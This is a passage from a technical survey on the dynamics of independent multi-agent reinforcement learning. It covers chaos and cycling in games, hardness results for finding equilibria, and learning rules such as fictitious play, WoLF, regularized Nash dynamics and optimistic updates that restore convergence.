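Matching pennies has too few dimensions for chaos under the replicator dynamics. Each agent's policy is one number, and the conserved quantity $G$ confines the pair to a closed curve. Rock-paper-scissors has two free probabilities per agent, so fixing $G$ leaves three dimensions, which is enough for chaos. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied reinforcement learners in a version where a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and a tie gives each agent its own fixed payoff. The game is zero-sum if the two tie payoffs sum to zero.

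*Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game* recounts earlier work that found simple or complex paths depending on the starting policies, with chaos in the zero-sum case. The paths stay at a constant Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium, but their movement at that distance can be unpredictable. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that this chaos does not harm the agents' average payoffs, which still reach the value of the game. In its own model, where agents with closely aligned interests learn with fixed step sizes, chaos harms the agents more because they keep miscoordinating and earn less than in equilibrium even on average.

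### How often random games settle

These examples show that cycles and chaos are possible but not how common they are. Galla and Farmer (2013) generated large two-player games with random payoffs and ran a learning rule on them. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the study to any number of players, $p$.

They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution and controlled how closely the players' payoffs for the same outcome were correlated. Each player keeps a score $Q(a)$ for each action and updates it by

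$$Q(a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(a)+v(a),\qquad \pi(a)\propto e^{\beta Q(a)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the player forgets old payoffs, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours high scores. The result depends mainly on $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha=0$ and small steps, the rule becomes the replicator dynamics.

| Payoffs | Large α/β (short memory) | Small α/β (long memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | One fixed point | Mostly chaos, with cycles near the boundary |
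| Aligned | One fixed point | Several fixed points; the starting policies decide which |

For games with uncorrelated payoffs and very many actions, Sanders and colleagues calculated that the single fixed point is stable only if $\alpha/\beta$ exceeds $\sqrt{e(p-1)}$, after rescaling $\beta$ for the number of actions. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. With many players, the threshold is about the same however strongly the payoffs are opposed. Any amount of forgetting stabilizes learning in two-player zero-sum games, but with three or more players, learning remains unstable for a range of $\alpha/\beta$.

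Sanders and colleagues' simulations of games with opposed payoffs agreed well with the theory for two players with 50 actions each, and less well for five players with four actions each. They could not simulate larger games, because a game with ten players and ten actions each has a hundred billion payoffs. They ran each setting from 500 random initial conditions for up to 500,000 steps, and counted a run as chaotic if by then it had neither settled nor entered a cycle. Some chaotic-looking runs eventually collapse to a fixed point, so this label is imperfect. They report that most of the complex runs had Lyapunov exponents indicating chaos, but they don't present those results. In one chaotic three-player run, the probability of a single action varied by a factor of up to $10^{20}$.

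A stable fixed point isn't necessarily a good outcome. Forgetting pulls each policy towards choosing at random, so players with very short memories converge partly because they hardly respond to payoffs. Random payoffs also lack the regularities of real tasks, where similar actions tend to have similar results. The survey therefore doesn't estimate how often practical training becomes chaotic.

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, questioned whether the number of players is what matters. In their model, each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours in a network and adds up the payoffs. The agents follow a small-step version of Q-learning in which an exploration rate $T$ pulls policies towards uniform. Hussain and colleagues proved that learning converges to a single point if every agent's rate satisfies

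$$T>\tfrac12\,\sigma\,d,$$

where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has and $\sigma$ measures how far the pairwise games are from zero-sum. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, any positive exploration rate is enough.

With 15 agents playing a variant of Shapley's game, for which $\sigma=2$, the bound is 2 in a ring and 14 in a fully connected network. In simulations, the exploration needed also did not grow with the number of agents in a ring, but grew linearly in fully connected networks. Part of this difference arises because each agent's payoffs are summed over its neighbours, so an agent with 14 neighbours has larger payoffs at stake. If each agent received the average over its neighbours instead, the bound would be 1 in both networks.

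### Policy gradient in linear-quadratic games

Many reinforcement learning tasks have continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied the simplest games of this type. Several agents act on one shared system with state $z$, which follows

$$z(t+1)=A\,z(t)+\sum_i B_i\,u_i(t),\qquad u_i(t)=-K_i\,z(t).$$

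The matrices $A$ and $B_i$ describe the system, and each agent learns its own $K_i$. Each agent's cost is quadratic in the state and its own control $u_i$. With one agent, policy gradient reaches the optimal policy.

With several agents, every point where all the gradients vanish is still a Nash equilibrium, so learning can't get stuck at a point that isn't one. But the equilibrium can be a saddle point, which attracts the joint policy from some directions and repels it in others. Agents that start at random near a saddle point will almost surely move away from it, however small their steps.

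Mazumdar and colleagues searched for such games among two-agent systems with a two-dimensional state, so each agent had two parameters. They ran three sweeps, each varying one setting and sampling 1,000 matrices $A$ for each value. Up to 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient avoids. The share was always at least 5% in two of the sweeps, but in the third they found none. The three sweeps share one combination of settings, where these counts are hard to reconcile, so the frequencies are only a rough guide.

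Mazumdar and colleagues then ran policy gradient in two of the games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium with a step size of 0.05. In one game, the strongest repelling direction has an eigenvalue of −0.21, so a small deviation in that direction doubles in about 66 steps. In both games the agents moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a cycle. Different starting points led to the same cycle, unlike in the zero-sum case, where each starting point has its own orbit. The time average of the parameters did not converge to the equilibrium. They observed these cycles in simulation but did not prove that they must occur.

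### From small games to neural networks

No general convergence guarantee is possible for these learning rules, because they can fail to converge in matching pennies and the linear-quadratic examples. Impossibility theorems address the separate question of whether some other independent rule could always converge.

The small games are much less useful for predicting what a neural network will do in a particular task. The replicator dynamics omit exploration, sampling noise, parameter sharing between states, experience replay and target networks, which are delayed copies of a network used to compute its training targets. Rudd-Jones and colleagues therefore measured the learning updates of independent deep Q-networks directly, in four two-action games and in Simple Spread, where three agents have to cover different landmarks without colliding. They estimated the Lyapunov exponent from 8 random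 seeds per game.

With small learning rates, tabular Q-learning and policy gradient closely followed the replicator dynamics in the two-action games. The deep Q-networks sometimes departed from these dynamics, for example by producing expanding cycles in matching pennies. That was the only game with a clearly positive exponent, 0.039. By the paper's criteria this is evidence of chaos, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe the behaviour as cyclical. An expanding spiral or random noise that pushes nearby states apart can also produce a positive exponent without chaos.

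The cycles in matching pennies weakened as the discount factor approached 1. When exploration ended completely, learning settled at a fixed point, but not at the game's mixed equilibrium, which greedy policies can't represent.

In Simple Spread, the exponent was close to zero, which Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret as a noisy cycle rather than chaos. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to practical training, but it covers only one algorithm in one cooperative task with three agents.

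## Impossibility and hardness results for independent learning

Several theorems limit how much any learning rule can improve on those that cycle. The oldest theorems depend on what the agents know and whether they act at random. Later theorems concern the amount of computation needed, and also apply when one computer trains all the agents.

### Deterministic rules that ignore other agents' payoffs

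A learning rule is uncoupled if no agent's update uses the other agents' payoff functions. Independent learners are uncoupled, and so are agents that can see each other's policies but don't know each other's payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no deterministic uncoupled rule that reacts only to the current policies reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Their theorem concerns continuous time, and it assumes some regularity conditions (recounted in Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024, *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*).

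Matching pennies shows the difficulty. With $p$ and $q$ again standing for the row and column players' probabilities of heads, the row player's payoffs make it indifferent at $q=½$. The equilibrium value of $p$ depends only on the column player's payoffs, and changing those payoffs can put it anywhere between 0 and 1. An uncoupled row player has to use the same rule in all these games, and in each of them play has to come to rest at the equilibrium. The row player must therefore stand still whenever $q=½$, whatever its own $p$. Likewise, the column player must stand still whenever $p=½$. Close to the equilibrium, this leaves

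$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx b\,(q-½),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}\approx c\,(p-½).$$

Each player's deviation changes at a rate that depends only on the other player's deviation, so neither player can correct its own. If the constants $b$ and $c$ have the same sign, some deviations grow exponentially. If they have opposite signs, the players circle, and only weaker effects that this approximation omits could make them converge.

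Adding a third player removes even that possibility. Suppose player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. By the same reasoning, the rate at which each player's strategy changes depends only on the deviation from equilibrium of the player it responds to. If the deviations are proportional to $e^{\lambda t}$, then $\lambda^3=k$, where $k$ is the product of the three constants. The regularity conditions exclude $k=0$, and every nonzero number has a cube root with a positive real part, so some deviations grow, and only exceptional starting points lead to the equilibrium.

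### Random search can succeed, slowly

The theorem doesn't cover rules that use randomness. In regret testing, which Foster and Young published in 2006, an agent keeps its policy if no other policy would have earned noticeably more, and otherwise draws a new one at random. The agent needs to know only its own rewards.

Yongacoglu and colleagues study the sequences of policies that such rules can produce. In a satisficing path, an agent that is playing a best response keeps its policy, and any other agent may switch to any policy. They prove that every finite one-shot game has a satisficing path from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium.

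In matching pennies, the path can take two steps. At heads-heads the row player is winning, so only the column player may move. If it moves to 25% heads, it may still change, because 0% would be better, and the row player now has a reason to change too. Both can then jump to 50%. This jump lowers the column player's average payoff from 0.5 to 0, so an agent that accepted only improvements would not make it. The general proof similarly begins by changing the policies of dissatisfied agents so that more agents become dissatisfied. It continues until no more can be made dissatisfied, then shows that one joint jump reaches an equilibrium.

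Whether agents can use mixed policies can affect whether they reach equilibrium. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024) gives examples where agents restricted to single actions can't reach an existing deterministic equilibrium from some starting points. For Markov games, *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) proves that satisficing paths to equilibrium exist with two players, or with any number of players in symmetric roles. For the symmetric case, it also gives an independent learning algorithm that reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability.

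But even when a path exists, the agents don't necessarily know which way to go, and random search may take a very long time to find it. Suppose every agent, picking at random, has to choose a policy in the right tenth of its range in the same period. This takes two agents 100 periods on average and ten agents 10 billion. Each period also has to be long enough to compare policies. With rewards of ±1, measuring an average payoff to within about 0.01 takes around 10,000 rounds.

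### An obstruction that more information doesn't remove

Hart and Mas-Colell's result concerns agents that don't know each other's payoffs. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) found a game in which convergence fails even with full information. They considered deterministic rules without memory that move the joint policy continuously, in discrete or continuous time. In this game, no such rule can meet both of these conditions: play from every starting point ends up in the set of Nash equilibria, and play can't keep returning to any point outside this set, even with arbitrarily small errors along the way.

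The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments in the four-dimensional space of joint policies. A learning rule that drew all play into the loop would continuously shrink a space with no holes onto a ring, which is impossible for much the same reason that nobody can pull a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it. Some starting points therefore never lead to the loop, and at one of them the rule leaves the policies unchanged even though they aren't an equilibrium.

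Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out two limits of this theorem. The game depends on exact numerical coincidences among its payoffs, which almost no games have. The theorem also requires the rule to treat all the equilibria on the loop alike. Without that requirement, the trivial rule of choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game. Milionis and colleagues partly answer the objection about coincidences by showing that slightly changing the payoffs gives a range of games where no rule of this kind converges, in a similarly strong sense, to approximate equilibria. Their numerical results cover errors of up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

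The trivial rule needs to know an equilibrium before it starts, so the remaining difficulty is finding one.

### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

Suppose a building has $2^m$ rooms, each with at most one door in and one door out. The entrance hall has only a door out, so the line of rooms that starts there must end at some other room. The task is to find any room other than the hall that is the end of a line, using a small program that returns the neighbours of any given room. With $m=100$, the building has about $10^{30}$ rooms, and following the line from the hall could take almost that many steps.

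PPAD is the class of problems that one can efficiently translate into this search. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for the whole class. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most researchers believe that PPAD-hard problems have no such algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

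Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in one-shot games with two players. This limits learning because a single computer can simulate all the agents. If each update took polynomial time and the agents always reached an equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds, the simulation would solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time. Unless that is possible, contrary to common belief, neither a better random search nor a central trainer that sees every payoff can find an equilibrium quickly in every game.

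This argument leaves open whether a rule could always converge to equilibrium by taking exponentially many steps, each computable in polynomial time. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that even such a rule would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every PPAD problem. They confirm this for the rule that moves straight towards an equilibrium, but give reasons why the usual methods of proof may not settle the general case.

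### What no-regret learning reaches in one-shot games

Agents can efficiently reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution over joint actions in which no agent would gain by switching to a single fixed action before seeing its own draw. When every agent's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the empirical distribution of their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of $\varepsilon$, because the two conditions are the same inequality. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) notes that many efficient algorithms achieve vanishing regret in one-shot games, even against opponents that adapt.

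The result can still include play that looks foolish. In the game where two friends choose between a concert and a film, suppose the row player can also turn up late to the film, which always costs it 0.1:

| | Column chooses concert | Column chooses film |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses film, on time | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row chooses film, late | −0.1, 0 | 0.9, 2 |

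Suppose a fair coin decides whether both players go to the concert or the film, and the row player always arrives late for the film. The row player earns 1.45 on average, but would earn 1 from its best fixed action, the concert. The column player earns 1.5 on average, and would also earn 1 from its best fixed action. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the row player half the time plays an action that is worse than another one whatever the column player does.

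Some no-regret rules avoid this outcome. Under multiplicative weights, the probability of arriving late shrinks towards zero relative to that of arriving on time. But the no-regret guarantee alone doesn't rule it out. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often credit no-regret self-play with reaching correlated equilibria, where an agent has no reason to disobey its instruction even after hearing it. Guaranteeing that requires a stronger property, no swap regret, under which an agent wouldn't have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

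### Why this doesn't carry over to Markov games

One could run a no-regret algorithm on a Markov game by treating each complete policy as a single action. But with 20 states and two actions per state, an agent has over a million deterministic policies, and each extra state doubles the number.

Another idea is to look for a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, with one distribution over joint actions for each state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that approximating one is PPAD-hard when the equilibrium condition must hold from every state, even with two players, a fixed discount factor and a fixed error. Their games are turn-based, like the two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.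 *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the hardness result to games that allow correlation, in which both players can affect the rewards in a state but only one controls the transitions.

The problem becomes easier if policies can depend on the time step. When the rules are known, working backward from the last step solves it in polynomial time. But to play the resulting policies, the agents need shared random numbers to coordinate their actions at each step.

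Foster and colleagues asked whether agents without shared random numbers could still all achieve vanishing regret in a Markov game if everyone ran the same algorithm. They compare each agent's reward with what it could have earned from any fixed policy, including policies that react to earlier events in the episode. The answer is no, in three versions:

- With two players who choose policies that depend only on the state and time step, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves this in every game, unless all PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms.
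- With three players, the same holds for policies that also depend on the history, under a slightly stronger assumption that excludes fast randomized algorithms too.
- If the game is unknown, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power is available. This version needs no unproven assumption.

All three results also apply to a central algorithm that outputs a list of joint policies in which the agents randomize independently. Independent learners produce such a list over $T$ episodes.

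For the two computational results, Foster and colleagues build a Markov game from a hard one-shot game. In the proof, a deviating agent uses the early part of an episode to work out which of the $T$ listed policies its opponents are following, then responds to that policy. If each observation rules out half the candidates, 20 observations are enough for a list of a million. The list has vanishing regret only if this deviation doesn't increase the agent's reward, and in that case an efficient algorithm can extract an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game from the list.

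V-learning avoids the result by using shared random numbers after training, so that the agents pick policies from the same point in their learning history. Under the same assumption about PPAD, the theorem for two players implies that there are games in which the policies V-learning plays during training don't have vanishing regret.

### The 2026 bounds

Yorulmaz and colleagues extended the hardness result to discounted games. They assume that the end-of-the-line problem takes exponential time, which is stronger than assuming it can't be solved in polynomial time. Under this assumption, for every fixed discount factor and every polynomial limit on the length of the list of independently randomized policies, there is a level of accuracy that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach in all games. The error at that level shrinks as a power of the game's size, because discounting makes the later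 rewards in the construction very small. The theorem covers only lists of this kind, so it doesn't conflict with the backward calculation.

They also give an algorithm for independent learners that works in all general-sum games. After $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, its error is at most a constant times $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$.

| Steps per episode | Exponent | Extra episodes to halve the bound | Extra episodes to cut it tenfold |
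|---|---|---|---|
| $H=1$ | −3/4 = −0.75 | 2.5 times as many | 22 times as many |
| $H=10$ | −3/31 ≈ −0.097 | 1,290 times as many | 21.5 billion times as many |

The constant also grows with $H$. In this version of the algorithm, each agent learns the exact Q-values of all its actions after every episode. A second version uses only the agent's own experience, but assumes that every state keeps occurring with some minimum probability.

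Longer episodes are harder because a deviation at an early step changes which later situations arise, and how often they arise depends on policies that are still changing. Yorulmaz and colleagues therefore make the agents learn very slowly at early steps and quickly at late ones. With $H=10$ and a million episodes, the step size for the first decision is about 168,000 times smaller than for the last.

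In a discounted game, the agents can ignore rewards far enough in the future. The number of episodes needed then grows faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$ but more slowly than an exponential, and the lower bound suggests that no algorithm can do much better. For $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 0.1, the calculation keeps 51 steps, and the guarantee requires more than $10^{66}$ episodes.

### Worst cases and typical games

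The proof needs that number to cover every possible game. Yorulmaz and colleagues ran the algorithm for 1,000 episodes on each of four small games, including a routing problem and a three-player public-goods game, and the error fell in all four. These games are too few and too small to establish what is typical, but they show how far a worst-case guarantee can be from an actual run.

The hardness theorems are limited in the same way, since they show only that every efficient algorithm fails on some games, which may be ones researchers built to encode a difficult search. They don't show how common hard games are, or that a warehouse or a market resembles one. They also describe how difficulty grows with the size of the game, so they can't explain why learning fails in a particular small game such as matching pennies, whose equilibrium can be found with one line of algebra. Some classes of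 games, including zero-sum and common-payoff games, have structure that learning rules can use to avoid these obstacles.

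## Learning rules and game structures that restore convergence

Many learning rules converge in particular classes of games. Most of them slow the movement of each agent's target, hold the target still for a while, or damp its cycling. In other cases, the game's structure helps agents converge because their rewards are so closely aligned that they all optimize the same function.

### Responding to averages

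In fictitious play, agents respond to the record of each other's past actions. After $t$ rounds, one more observation changes the recorded frequencies by at most $1/(t+1)$, so what each agent responds to changes more and more slowly. Fictitious play can still fail to converge in Shapley's game, but it converges in zero-sum matrix games, as Robinson proved in 1951, and in common-payoff matrix games, as Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recounts both results.

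For matching pennies, a short calculation shows why. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' average play so far, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads. The row player shows heads when $y$ is positive, and the column player shows tails when $x$ is positive. In continuous time the averages follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(y)-x}{t},\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\frac{-\operatorname{sign}(x)-y}{t}.$$

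The sign terms cancel in the rate of change of $|x|+|y|$, leaving $-(|x|+|y|)/t$. The sum therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Because it equals the combined exploitability of the two average policies, those averages converge, although the actions themselves do not. When play happens in separate rounds, the players overshoot slightly at each switch, which slows the decline to roughly $1/\sqrt t$.

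Averaging is less useful in Markov games. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it turns left at two junctions in a row. If it spends half of training turning left at both and half turning right at both, it earns ½ on average. Averaging its policy at each junction produces a policy that turns left half the time at each, which earns only ¼. The stage games also change as the agents' strategies change, so the theorems for repeated matrix games do not apply. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2017) recounts that one extension of fictitious play fails to converge even with two states and two agents with two actions each.

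### Learning at unequal speeds

Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, introduced the WoLF ("win or learn fast") principle, under which an agent learns slowly while winning and quickly while losing.

WoLF's effect is easy to calculate in the $xy$ game, where the first agent, which tries to raise $xy$, is winning when $xy>0$. If the winner moves at speed $s$ and the loser at speed $f$, then during that part of the loop

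$$\frac{dx}{dt}=s\,y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-f\,x,$$

and $fx^2+sy^2$ stays constant. A quarter-turn that starts at (0, 1) therefore ends at $x=\sqrt{s/f}$. The agents then swap speeds, and the next quarter-turn shrinks the distance by the same factor. If the loser learns twice as fast as the winner, each full loop brings the agents four times closer to the equilibrium.

An agent can't tell whether it is winning in this sense without knowing the equilibrium, so the practical version compares the agent's current policy with the average of its past policies. Bowling proved convergence for a class of matrix games, but the evidence for games with several states was experimental.

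Agents can also learn at permanently different speeds. With $s$ and $f$ fixed in the equations above, the agents still cycle around an ellipse. But in matching pennies, $x$ and $y$ must stay between −1 and 1. If $x$ starts at 0.9, the fast player soon reaches $y=-1$ and stays there until $x$ falls to 0. From then on $fx^2+sy^2=s$, so $x$ stays within $\sqrt{s/f}$ of the equilibrium. If $f$ is 10,000 times $s$, the slow player's exploitability then stays at or below 0.01, while the fast player keeps swinging between always heads and always tails.

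Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for policy gradient in zero-sum Markov games. One player learns faster and stays close to a best response, so the slower player is in effect reducing its own exploitability, which depends only on its own policy. Exploitability isn't convex in that policy, but when one player's policy is fixed, the other can't get stuck at a policy that only a large change would improve, provided that training visits the relevant states often enough.

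For a target error of $\varepsilon$, the theorem uses step sizes proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ for the slow player and $\varepsilon^6$ for the fast one. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the slow player's steps are about 32,000 times smaller, ignoring constants. The number of episodes is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game. The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over its policies during training, so an engineer would have to pick one of those policies at random. The players also have to agree beforehand on who will be slow.

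### Slow values inside each agent

The players don't need different roles if each one learns some of its own quantities more slowly than others. In the method of Sayin and colleagues, each agent keeps Q-values for its own actions and updates a separate estimate of each state's value in smaller steps. If the state values were constant, the agents would face a fixed matrix game in each state. They could solve it by choosing actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. Because the values change slowly, the agents can adapt as each matrix game changes.

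Unlike minimax-Q, this method doesn't require an agent to know the opponent's actions, that the game is zero-sum, or even that it has an opponent. The agent needs only the state and its own rewards. It divides each Q-value update by the probability of the action it took, so that estimates for rare actions don't lag behind. During learning, the two agents' value estimates don't sum exactly to zero, so the stage games are not quite zero-sum at first. Much of the proof shows that this mismatch disappears.

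Under the theorem, the value estimates and a weighted average of the policies converge to equilibrium if every state remains reachable whatever the agents do and the temperature falls slowly to zero. If every state can be reached from every other, but the agents could avoid the actions that lead there, the temperature has to stay above a small positive level, which leaves an error proportional to that level. A crate that breaks permanently violates both reachability conditions, because the agents can never return to the states where it was whole.

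In simulations with five states, the Q-value step on the $c$-th visit to a state was $c^{-0.9}$ and the value step was $1/c$. After a million visits, the value step was only about four times smaller than the Q-value step. The proof relies on a separation of speeds that is complete only in the limit, and the theorem gives no convergence rate.

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, added a third learning speed. The Q-values change fastest, the policy more slowly and the state values slowest. At each step, the policy moves slightly towards the current best response, so it is a running average of past best responses. The agent plays this average, whereas fictitious play only records it.

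The same rule works in two-agent zero-sum games and in common-payoff games with any number of agents. In the common-payoff case the value update is not a contraction, so the proof shows that the estimated values converge because they are bounded and can eventually fall only by vanishing amounts. In both cases, an agent can eventually gain at most $2\epsilon R/(1-\gamma)^2$ by deviating, where $\epsilon$ is the exploration rate and $R$ is the largest mean reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $R=1$, this bound is 2, while returns range from −10 to 10. The proof assumes that every joint action can lead from any state to any other in one step. Littman's soccer game doesn't satisfy this, since a player can't cross the field in one move.

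### Holding policies fixed

Q-learning finds a best response to partners who don't change, so agents can divide training into phases and change their policies only between phases. During a phase, each agent runs Q-learning while following a fixed policy, apart from occasional random actions. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is no longer a best response may switch to one. Arslan and Yüksel use this idea with inertia, meaning that an agent sometimes keeps its old policy even when a better one is available.

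The coordination game with two matching pairs of actions shows why inertia helps. If the agents start mismatched and both switch actions in every phase, they never coordinate. If each switches with probability ½ instead, there is a ½ chance in each phase that exactly one switches, so they coordinate after two phases on average.

Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence for weakly acyclic games. In these games, some sequence of improvements leads from any deterministic joint policy to a deterministic equilibrium, with one agent switching to a best response at each step. The class includes common-payoff games but not matching pennies, which has no deterministic equilibrium.

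All agents have to start and end their phases together. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, removed this requirement by keeping the Q-learning step size constant. If an agent averages all its data equally and its partner changes policy after 1,000 updates, the old data still make up half of the average at update 2,000. With a constant step size of 0.1, their weight falls to 0.5% after 50 new updates. Inertia gives each agent time to correct its estimates before too many others change policy. With suitable settings, the agents are at an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired, which is weaker than the original guarantee that they eventually stop changing policies.

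### Pulling policies towards a reference

Regularization adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In the $xy$ game, suppose each agent's step also moves it a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the way to zero:

$$x'=(1-\eta\tau)x+\eta y,\qquad y'=(1-\eta\tau)y-\eta x.$$

The cross terms cancel again, and each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2$. With $\eta=\tau=0.1$ this factor is 0.9901, so the distance halves about every 139 steps. Without the pull, the distance doubled in the same time. For small steps, a pull $\tau$ just over half the step size is enough to turn the outward spiral inward.

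In this example the reference is already the equilibrium, which agents normally don't know. If the reference is $(1,0)$ instead, the agents spiral in at the same rate, but to the point

$$x=\frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2},\qquad y=-\frac{\tau}{1+\tau^2}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$ this is about (0.01, −0.10). The agents have settled away from the equilibrium, at a tenth of the reference's distance from it.

Regularized Nash dynamics removes this bias by moving the reference. Once the agents' policies settle, they become the new reference and the process repeats. In this example, each round divides the distance from the equilibrium by ten, so three rounds bring it to 0.001. Google DeepMind used this method to train DeepNash to play the board game Stratego through self-play. DeepNash reduces each player's reward for departing from its reference policy and adds the same amount to the opponent's reward, which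 keeps the game zero-sum. The convergence proof applies to the exact dynamics, which DeepNash's neural networks only approximate.

Magnetic mirror descent is a related rule in discrete steps. The agent's next policy maximizes

$$\langle q,\pi\rangle-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

where $q$ holds its current action values, $\rho$ is the reference or "magnet", and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last term only limits how far the policy moves in one step, so it causes no bias. In zero-sum matrix games with small enough steps, the current policies converge exponentially fast to the equilibrium of the regularized game. To reach the original equilibrium, the agents have to reduce $\tau$ gradually or move the magnet.

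Removing the bias can take many rounds if agents learn only from their own rewards. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied agents whose policies are more random at a higher temperature $\tau$ in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*. In zero-sum matrix games, the current policies approach the regularized equilibrium with an error proportional to $1/K$ after $K$ rounds, but the constant grows exponentially as $\tau$ falls. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and $\tau=0.1$, an agent may try its worse action only once in 500 million rounds. The theorem then requires policy steps more than $10^{28}$ times smaller than the Q-value steps.

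In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) avoids such small probabilities with a different penalty, the negative sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities. This penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The agents receive bandit feedback, meaning they see only the rewards of the actions they take. They reduce the penalty's weight during training, but more slowly when their value estimates lag behind. They also hold the state values fixed until they have at least one new observation from every state, so that no stage game changes repeatedly before they can learn it.

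Zhang proves that the two players' combined gain from deviating is at most proportional to $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. With high probability, the bound holds for the policies in use at every step. The earlier bound for the same setting was slightly worse than $t^{-1/9}$. Halving the new bound takes about 16 times as many steps, while halving the old one takes more than 512 times as many. The proof assumes a limit on the expected time to reach any state from any other, whatever stationary policies the players use.

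### Anticipating the next gradient

An optimistic update adds the latest change in the gradient to the gradient itself, as if the next change would be the same. In the $xy$ game, the first agent's step is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t+\eta\,(y_t-y_{t-1}).$$

The second agent has just moved by about $-\eta x$, so the extra term is about $-\eta^2x$. This term pulls $x$ towards zero, like the regularizer with $\tau=\eta$. But it comes from the agents' movement and disappears when they stop, so it causes no bias. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance to the equilibrium eventually halves about every 137 steps.

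Zhang notes that optimistic methods converge in zero-sum matrix games if agents see their full gradients. Noisy rewards make this harder. At $x=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the gradient changes by only 0.01, and an agent would need about 10,000 rounds to measure that change. In 2021, Wei and colleagues extended the optimistic method to Markov games and bounded the error of the final policies by $t^{-1/8}$. Sayin and colleagues point out that when the agents learn from samples, they have to coordinate to play several steps at each iteration.

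### Games with a shared potential

A Markov potential game has a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy that records every agent's gain from changing its own policy. If $V_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected return, then for every agent and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi).$$

In a common-payoff game, the shared return is itself such a function.

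So agent $i$'s gradient with respect to its own parameters is the same for $V_i$ and $\Phi$. When all the agents take independent gradient steps with the same step size $\eta$, together they perform gradient ascent on $\Phi$. If the gradient of $\Phi$ changes at a rate of at most $L$ and $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, each joint step raises $\Phi$ by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$, so the agents can't cycle, just as a single agent can't. The $xy$ game has no potential, because the potential's slope would have to be $y$ in the $x$ direction and $-x$ in the $y$ direction, which would make its mixed second derivative both 1 and −1.

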